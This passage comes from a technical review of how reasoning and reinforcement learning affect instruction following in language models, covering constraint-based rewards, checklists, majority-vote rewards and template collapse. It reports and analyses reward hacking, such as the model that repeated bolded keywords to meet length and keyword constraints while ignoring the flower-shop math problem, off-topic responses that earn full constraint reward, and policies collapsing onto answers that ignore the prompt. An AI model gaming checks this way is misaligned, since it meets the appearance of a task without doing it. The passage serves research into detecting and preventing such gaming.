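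Some decline is unavoidable because attention weights over all earlier tokens sum to one. If a model spread its attention evenly, each token of a 100-token prompt would get 1 percent at the start of an answer. After 400 tokens of reasoning, each would get 0.2 percent, even though the model still gave the constraint as much weight as any other text of the same length. The measure also leaves out attention to any copy of the constraint in the reasoning. The larger decline in failed cases is more informative, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers did not test whether raising attention to the constraints would restore compliance.

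Li and colleagues' own data on length give little support to the distance explanation. For each model and benchmark, they correlated the number of reasoning tokens with the change in score that reasoning produced. The correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, and they concluded that there is no meaningful relationship.

The disagreement with Fu and colleagues may come partly from differences in the models and tasks. Most of the models Li and colleagues tested were ordinary models given a reasoning prompt, and these usually write far less than a reasoning model does on an AIME problem. The two most negative correlations, −0.18 and −0.16 on IFEval, came from the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But a correlation of −0.18 would account for only about 3 percent of the variation, and neither model showed a similar relationship on ComplexBench.

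### Overwriting earlier training

Developers usually teach a model to follow instructions before they train it to reason, and the reasoning training changes parameters that instruction following may depend on. A model could become worse at following instructions this way even if its answers stayed short. This cause overlaps with the lack of a reward for following instructions, because a reward that doesn't measure compliance does nothing to reverse harmful changes.

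The distilled models' drops of 12 to 23 points on IFEval are consistent with overwriting. SFT on another model's reasoning traces trains a student to reproduce that text even where it differs greatly from the student's own, whereas reinforcement learning uses the policy's own rollouts, which should limit the change. Wei and colleagues cite several 2026 studies that found reinforcement learning often preserves other abilities better than SFT when both reach the same performance on the target task. The Qwen2.5-7B runs by Fu and colleagues fit this pattern, with 33 fully compliant responses after SFT and 44 after GRPO alone.

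To see which token probabilities changed, Wei and colleagues also fed text from the base model to the version trained on mathematics and looked at the 10 percent of positions where the two models' predictions differed most. On IFEval prompts, the trained model's most likely token at these positions was among the base model's top three 97 to 99 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning had mostly changed the order of the base model's most likely tokens.

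This makes it unlikely that those runs entirely erased the ability to follow instructions, but a change in which output the model prefers can be enough to break an instruction. In the format experiment by Chang and colleagues, the model only had to prefer a box where it had previously preferred hash signs. Restating the constraint made Qwen3-32B follow many more instructions without any training, so it had not lost the ability to follow them. Similarly, GPT-OSS-20B went from never reasoning in capitals to doing so on 35 percent of the relevant prompts after only 238 training examples. A model that still has the ability can probably recover with much less training than it would need to learn the skill from scratch.

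## Rewarding instruction following, and how those rewards are exploited

If a model stops following instructions because it isn't rewarded for following them, the direct remedy is to add such a reward. This is easy for many constraints, because a short program can count sentences, look for commas or check that a text is valid JSON. Developers can then train a model on these constraints with the algorithms they already use for mathematics.

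### Building the prompts and the checkers

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, built their training prompts from ordinary requests in a public SFT dataset. To each request they added up to six constraints from a list of templates. A template such as "at most N sentences" comes with a Python function that checks the response, and the software fills in N at random. A list of conflicts keeps contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. The reward for a response adds up the constraints it meets:

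$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Here v_i is 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the constraint's weight. GRPO then compares 16 responses to each prompt.

The templates included the 25 from IFEval and 29 new ones. To test whether models can follow constraints they weren't trained on, the researchers also built IFBench, a set of 300 prompts with 58 other constraints. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Many models scored above 80 percent on IFEval in 2025, but leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50 percent on IFBench.

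The table shows how the training affected an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model that had already gone through SFT and preference training. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the model's answers to general requests with a reference model's answers. MMLU and BBH test knowledge and reasoning.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
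| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| BBH | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The gain of 19 points on IFBench shows that the training carries over to unseen constraints, though unevenly. Success rose from 7 to 48 percent on constraints about individual words, but only from 45 to 53 percent on counting constraints. Models also seem to learn the particular values used in training along with the rule. In one test, the training prompts set limits of 20 to 40 sentences and the test prompts set limits of 1 to 20, and the ranges for other constraints differed in a similar way. Models trained this way scored lower than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as training on the tested range alone. Training on up to five or six constraints per prompt also helped, although the test prompts have three at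 most.

*VerIF* (2025) reports that when two SFT models had 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt instead of one, the share of prompts for which at least one response met all the constraints rose by more than 20 percent. Reinforcement learning can make such successes more common, although with 64 attempts a model will also meet some constraints by luck.

The same checkers can produce training pairs for DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO and DPO on the same prompts, starting from the same Tülu model. GRPO scored 89.7 percent on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7 percent, but on IFBench they scored 30.6 and 29.3 percent. In this comparison, the advantage of reinforcement learning was therefore mostly on constraints that the model had practised.

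The experiments also qualify the finding that reasoning hurts compliance. The base model Llama 3.1 8B, trained to reason before answering and rewarded for meeting constraints, scored 54.1 percent on IFBench. The Tülu model, which has the same base but was trained without the special reasoning format, scored 44.6 percent. The gap was similar for Qwen2.5-7B, where the base model scored 53.7 percent and the instruction-tuned version 45.9 percent. Reasoning may explain these gaps, but the base models also had a much higher length limit and a different starting point.

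### Constraints met, task neglected

The 12-point fall on AlpacaEval is the main sign of harm. To examine it, Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts as if the prompts had contained no constraints. On both tests, it rated the responses from before the constraint training higher. Some loss of this kind is unavoidable, since a tiramisu recipe that may not use any word twice will be worse than one without that constraint.

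A reward for following instructions produced both text degeneration and instruction ignoring in one response. The training prompt was a mathematics problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the highest profit. It also required at least 972 words, four keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted passages. The trained model wrote the keywords and "interview" in bold, over and over, and never mentioned the shop. Repeating a few words is the easiest way to reach a minimum length, and the reward did not depend on the answer to the mathematics problem.

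The researchers call this over-optimization and do not report how often it happened. The version trained from the Qwen2.5 base model scored only 1.1 percent on AlpacaEval and 15.3 percent on GSM8K. The researchers attribute these scores to the lack of any other post-training. This is plausible, but they do not report the base model's own scores, so it is unclear how much the constraint reward contributed.

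### Making the reward conditional on the task

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article in three sentences, without commas. Each of the two constraints is worth one point, and the policy writes four responses:

- A is a good summary that meets both constraints.
- B consists of three sentences about the weather, without commas.
- C is a good summary in three sentences, but it contains a comma.
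- D is a good summary in four sentences, with commas.

With the constraint reward alone, B scores as high as A. B is also much easier to write, because the same three sentences work for every article.

Pyatkin and colleagues propose adding a reward model, which scores the whole response. With V for the constraint reward and S for the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

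They set the threshold α to 7, roughly the reward model's average score. A stricter rule would give the constraint reward only when S exceeds α, and 0 otherwise. The table compares the rules, assuming that the three summaries score above the threshold and B does not. Each cell shows the reward, then the GRPO advantage.

| Response | Constraints only | Pyatkin and colleagues' rule | Strict condition |
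|---|---|---|---|
| A: good summary, both constraints met | 2 / 0.90 | 3 / 1.27 | 2 / 1.51 |
| B: irrelevant, both constraints met | 2 / 0.90 | 1.5 / −0.12 | 0 / −0.90 |
| C: good summary, one constraint met | 1 / −0.30 | 2 / 0.35 | 1 / 0.30 |
| D: good summary, no constraint met | 0 / −1.51 | 0 / −1.50 | 0 / −0.90 |

The constraint reward alone makes the weather sentences more likely and the good summary with one comma less likely. Both of the other rules reverse this. However, the middle rule discourages B only because A and C are in the group. If the policy had written only B and D, B would have scored 1.5 against D's 0, and the update would have reinforced it. B scores 0 under the strict condition, and no response scores less, so its advantage can never be positive. But the strict condition also weakens the signal early in training, because the policy learns nothing from a group without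 an acceptable answer.

The middle rule restored most of the lost quality. AlpacaEval rose from 21.3 to 31.6 percent, close to the original 33.5. IFEval fell from 92.2 to 86.1 percent and IFBench from 44.6 to about 30. The researchers describe the model as slightly worse at following instructions, but on IFBench, which tests unseen constraints, it kept only about 4.5 of the 19 points gained in training. Part of this difference may come from the shorter run, which lasted 1,100 steps instead of their typical 2,000 or so.

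If the reward model's score only determines whether a response passes, raising the score above the pass mark adds no reward. This also gives the policy little incentive to produce text that the reward model greatly overrates. But irrelevant text still receives the full bonus if the reward model wrongly passes it.

### Constraint rewards alongside reasoning rewards

A reasoning model also needs to keep solving problems. On MathIF, adding constraints to a problem made most models less accurate, so a reward for constraints alone could plausibly come at the expense of correctness. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, trained models on both kinds of reward in one run. They mixed 6,430 mathematics and science problems with 13,570 prompts that contained one to five constraints. A problem earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A prompt with k constraints earns the average

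$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

where r_i is the score for constraint i. This method combines the two rewards across prompts, not within a response. No response earns credit for being both correct and compliant, so the training does not directly teach the policy to manage both at once, as MathIF requires.

Programs check 23 types of constraint, such as JSON format. Another 25 types, such as writing for a particular audience or in the style of a given author, need judgement. For these, Ren and colleagues train a classifier on the model's own responses. They add constraints to a request one at a time and collect a response at each stage. If the third constraint is to write for high school students, they treat the response to the prompt with three constraints as meeting it and the response to the prompt with two as not meeting it. The classifier learns from such pairs to estimate the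 probability that a new response meets a constraint, and this probability is the reward.

These labels can be wrong, since a response may suit high school students without being asked to. Still, the constructed data scored 94 for agreement with a small set of human rankings, where 100 is perfect. The classifier scored 61. QwQ-32B was a better judge, scoring 73, but it took 35.7 seconds to judge a group of responses that the classifier scored in 0.3 seconds. GPT-4o wrote the constraints, so the researchers' description of the method as free of outside supervision is true of the labels but not of the whole procedure.

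The classifier takes the constraint and the response as input, but not the original request, so a text that suits high school students could get the highest score whatever its subject. The summary example has the same loophole.

Instruction following improved in all four models, including on ComplexBench, which was not part of the design of the training constraints.

| Model | IFEval before → after (%) | ComplexBench before → after (%) |
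|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.3 → 58.8 | 39.8 → 43.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.7 → 71.7 | 55.2 → 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned to reason | 72.3 → 83.9 | 63.3 → 66.7 |
| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.7 → 87.1 | 68.5 → 71.1 |

The gains are much smaller on ComplexBench than on IFEval, as one would expect if part of the improvement is specific to familiar constraints. Scores on WritingBench, which rates writing quality, rose slightly for three models and fell from 7.6 to 7.1 for the strongest. This drop is similar to Tülu's decline on AlpacaEval, but milder.

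R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 52.0 percent across six reasoning tests both before and after the training. Its score rose from 69.5 to 71.9 percent on a logic test, but fell from 38.7 to 36.0 on AIME 2025 and from 51.2 to 49.9 on AIME 2024. The Qwen2.5 model's scores on both AIME tests also fell, by less than a point each. Each of these declines could be noise, but all four were on the hardest mathematics in the set. The experiment had no run without the mathematics and science problems, so it shows that the mixture preserves reasoning, but not that a constraint reward alone would.

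In two separate ablations on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model, removing the programs and leaving the classifier to score every constraint lowered IFEval from 71.7 to 67.5 percent, and training only on the full prompts, without the simpler versions, lowered it to 67.7 percent. A likely reason for the second drop is that rollouts for a hard prompt tend to fail on the same constraints, which leaves GRPO with few differences to learn from.

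### Checklists for what no program can check

Many real requests, such as "explain this to my grandmother without being condescending", have no simple test. A judge model can still score responses to them if the developer first breaks each request into separate questions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) defines a checklist as a list of yes-or-no requirements for one instruction, where a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. Each requirement should be objective and cover a single aspect. The stated reason is that rewards granted by mistake often harm reinforcement learning more than rewards withheld by mistake.

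A language model writes the checklist and gives every item a weight between 0 and 100. The method also adds a universal item requiring the response to directly address the request without off-topic material. This item lowers the reward for the weather sentences, but how much depends on how the method combines the items. Suppose the universal item has a weight of 100 and the two constraints 50 each. If the reward is the weighted share of items met, the weather sentences still get half the points, as much as a good summary that breaks both constraints. If a response must meet every item to get any reward, they get nothing.

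*CM2* (2026) applies checklists to agents that use software tools over several turns of conversation. Each turn has its own list, and a judge model reads the history so far and marks every item as satisfied or not. The argument for binary marks is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which magnifies small errors of judgement. If a judge grades four equally good responses 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1, they get the same advantages as three wrong answers and one right one. With binary marks, all four would probably get the same score and so contribute nothing to the update. But the judge's mark on a borderline item can flip by chance, which produces the largest possible error on that item.

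Reward quality depends on the checklist as well as the judge. In *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, human annotators first correct each checklist by removing invented constraints, adding missing ones and making sure that each item makes sense on its own. They then mark every constraint as followed or not followed. An automatic training pipeline usually lacks the correction step, and the policy can break any constraint missing from the list without losing reward. A badly chosen item can also do harm, as in the rubric rewards that, according to Xie and colleagues, encouraged models to recheck their work endlessly.

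### Output that no longer depends on the prompt

The weather sentences point to an extreme form of instruction ignoring, in which the policy writes the same thing whatever the prompt says. Mutual information measures how far a policy has moved in this direction. For a prompt X and a response Y it is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where H(Y) is the entropy of responses across all prompts and H(Y|X) is the average entropy of responses to a single prompt. Suppose there are four equally common prompts, and the policy has four equally likely responses to each. If all 16 responses are different, H(Y) is 2.77 nats and H(Y|X) is 1.39, so the mutual information is 1.39. That is enough to identify the prompt from the response every time. If the policy uses the same four responses for every prompt, H(Y) is also 1.39 and the mutual information is zero. The entropy for a single prompt is 1.39 in both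 cases, so a team that monitors only this entropy would not notice the difference.

Rewards that a model derives from its own answers are an obvious risk, because they need not depend on anything outside the model. One such method replaces the answer key with a majority vote. The policy answers a question many times, and each rollout earns 1 if it gives the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state as a proposition that this makes the policy collapse onto the answer it initially finds most probable for a given prompt. As training proceeds, the probability of that answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct.

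The argument is short if the policy chooses directly among final answers and the group is large enough for y* to win every vote. Write p* for the probability of y* and p_j for that of another answer j. The average reward is p*, so y* has an advantage of 1 − p* and every other answer has −p*. Using the earlier formula for the odds between two answers,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p^*}{p_j} = p^*(1-p^*) + p_j\,p^* = p^*(1 - p^* + p_j)$$

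This is positive as long as p* is below 1, so the probability of y* keeps rising relative to that of every other answer. If a model gives the wrong answer 12 in 40 percent of cases, the right answer 15 in 35 percent and other answers in the rest, training on the vote will lead it to answer 12 every time.

In a small group, a less probable answer sometimes wins by chance, so the final winner may not be the answer that was most probable at the start. If two answers have probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, the less probable one wins in 35 percent of groups of three rollouts. A KL penalty would keep the final winner's probability slightly below 1, but the difference is negligible with the coefficient of 0.0001 that Zhang and colleagues used in their training.

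The proposition applies to each prompt separately, so it implies nothing about whether different prompts get the same answer. A policy that always answers 4 to "2 + 2" and 6 to "3 + 3" has collapsed in the proposition's sense, yet both answers are correct and each identifies its prompt. H(Y|X), the variety of answers to each prompt, falls to zero, but the mutual information between prompts and answers can still be as high as H(Y), the variety of answers across all prompts.

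Zhang and colleagues give an example of reward hacking in which a policy answers 0 to every problem. Such a policy would also earn the maximum reward, because its votes are unanimous. All its advantages would then be zero, so the vote would never move it out of that state. Answers that ignore the prompt can therefore earn full reward, but the proposition does not show that training leads to them. That would require a preference learned on some prompts to carry over to others through the policy's parameters.

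Voting also works better in practice than one might expect from the proposition, since the most common answer is often right. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 67.8 percent on MATH-500 after training on votes and 67.4 percent after ordinary GRPO with the true answers. However, the training curves show that the vote becomes less accurate and performance collapses as training continues, so the 67.8 percent score was presumably measured before the collapse.

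The paper's alternative, CoVo, measures which of the group's final answers the model finds most likely at each step before the answer. A rollout gets a higher reward if its own final answer is the most likely one early and consistently. This is a useful signal because, on MMLU, a correct response's own answer was the most likely at 82 percent of steps on average, compared with 24 percent for incorrect responses. CoVo scored 68.2 percent on MATH-500 with the same model, and its reward stayed accurate for longer. However, it has no special protection against a policy that answers 0 to everything. If every rollout gives the same answer, that answer is the most likely at every step because there is no other to compare it with. CoVo also gives a bonus for less predictable text, but this could vary the wording without making the answer depend on the problem.

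### When an agent's reasoning becomes a template

A policy's reasoning can also turn into boilerplate while its actions still depend on the prompt. In the earlier RAGEN experiments, agents repeated a rewarded phrase until training failed. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a less visible version called template collapse. The agent's reasoning still varies between attempts, so entropy looks normal, but it no longer depends much on the situation. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, "I should plan carefully and move the box toward its target" would fit any position on the board.

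Their test takes a batch of P prompts, with G samples of reasoning for each, and computes the probability the model assigns to each sample under every prompt. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, a sample should be most probable under the prompt that produced it. The retrieval accuracy is the share of samples for which this is true. If the reasoning is purely templated, the accuracy falls to 1/P, or 12.5 percent for eight prompts. The test needs no second model, but it has to score every sample under every prompt, which means 1,024 pairs for 128 samples and eight prompts.

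A second measure estimates mutual information from the same scores:

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i,k}\frac{1}{|Z_{ik}|}\left(\log p(Z_{ik}\mid X_i) - \log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j} p(Z_{ik}\mid X_j)\right)$$

Z_ik is the kth sample for prompt X_i, and |Z_ik| is its length in tokens. The difference in brackets is near zero for a template and cannot exceed log P, because the sum includes the sample's own prompt. For eight prompts the limit is 2.08 nats, which is 0.021 per token in a sample of 100 tokens and 0.010 in one of 200. A model that writes shorter reasoning can therefore raise this estimate even if its reasoning depends no more on the prompt. Reasoning became shorter in all eight training runs for which Wang and colleagues plot length. Retrieval accuracy avoids the problem because it compares the same sample across prompts.

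In Sokoban, retrieval accuracy dropped well before the agent's success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual information measure had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. Some runs had low mutual information even though their output was almost perfectly formatted.

A correlation of 0.39 allows large exceptions, and the paper's comparisons contain several. The Sokoban run with the highest success rate in one set, 45 percent, had a retrieval accuracy of only 36 percent, while the baseline had a retrieval accuracy of 54 percent and a success rate of 17 percent. Another run reached 91 percent retrieval accuracy and 16 percent success. Retrieval accuracy measures whether reasoning depends on the prompt, not whether the reasoning is good, so reasoning that merely copied the prompt would score very well.

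Wang and colleagues explain template collapse by the balance of forces in each update. The part of the update that comes from the reward is limited by how much rewards vary among rollouts for the same prompt:

$$\|g_{task}(x)\| \le C\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)}$$

Here C is a constant. When rewards hardly vary, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus (a term that rewards random choices) still apply at full strength. The researchers argue that these terms act the same way on every prompt and gradually erase the differences in how the model responds to them.

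Their measurements support the first half of this account. The reward's contribution grew steadily with the variance of rewards, while that of the other two terms stayed flat. They also trained four Sokoban agents, each on a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by variance. The agent trained on the highest-variance prompts succeeded 21.1 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for the agent trained on the lowest. The mutual information measure fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

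It is less certain that the KL penalty makes the model's reasoning depend less on the prompt. The penalty pulls the policy toward a reference model whose reasoning does depend on the prompt, so it should preserve some of that dependence. The entropy bonus is a more likely cause, because it rewards variety regardless of what the prompt contains.

The remedy adapts the filter from the first RAGEN study. It keeps the prompts with the most varied rewards until they account for 90 percent of the batch's total variance, rather than keeping a fixed share, so it keeps fewer when only a few are informative. In one Sokoban comparison, it kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of eight and raised success from 12.9 to 23.6 percent. With PPO and a 3-billion-parameter model, average success on four tasks rose from 67.6 to 74.5 percent. But on the frozen lake task with GRPO, success fell by 3 points, probably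 because the variance was similar for all prompts and the filter discarded useful data.

Keeping all the prompts but only the best and worst rollouts for each also raised success in Sokoban, to 16.8 percent, but the mutual information estimate fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Success in Sokoban can therefore rise without the reasoning depending more on the prompt, so a team that wants readable, relevant reasoning has to measure it separately from success.

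Testing responses trained with constraint rewards requires a narrower swap than the one in *RAGEN-2*. The *RAGEN-2* test would easily match the word list to the flower-shop prompt because the list contains the required keywords, even though it ignores the question. To find out whether a response depends on the task, a tester can keep the constraints fixed and swap only the article or the numbers in the problem. This swap would make a real summary far less probable but would barely change the probability of the three sentences about the weather.
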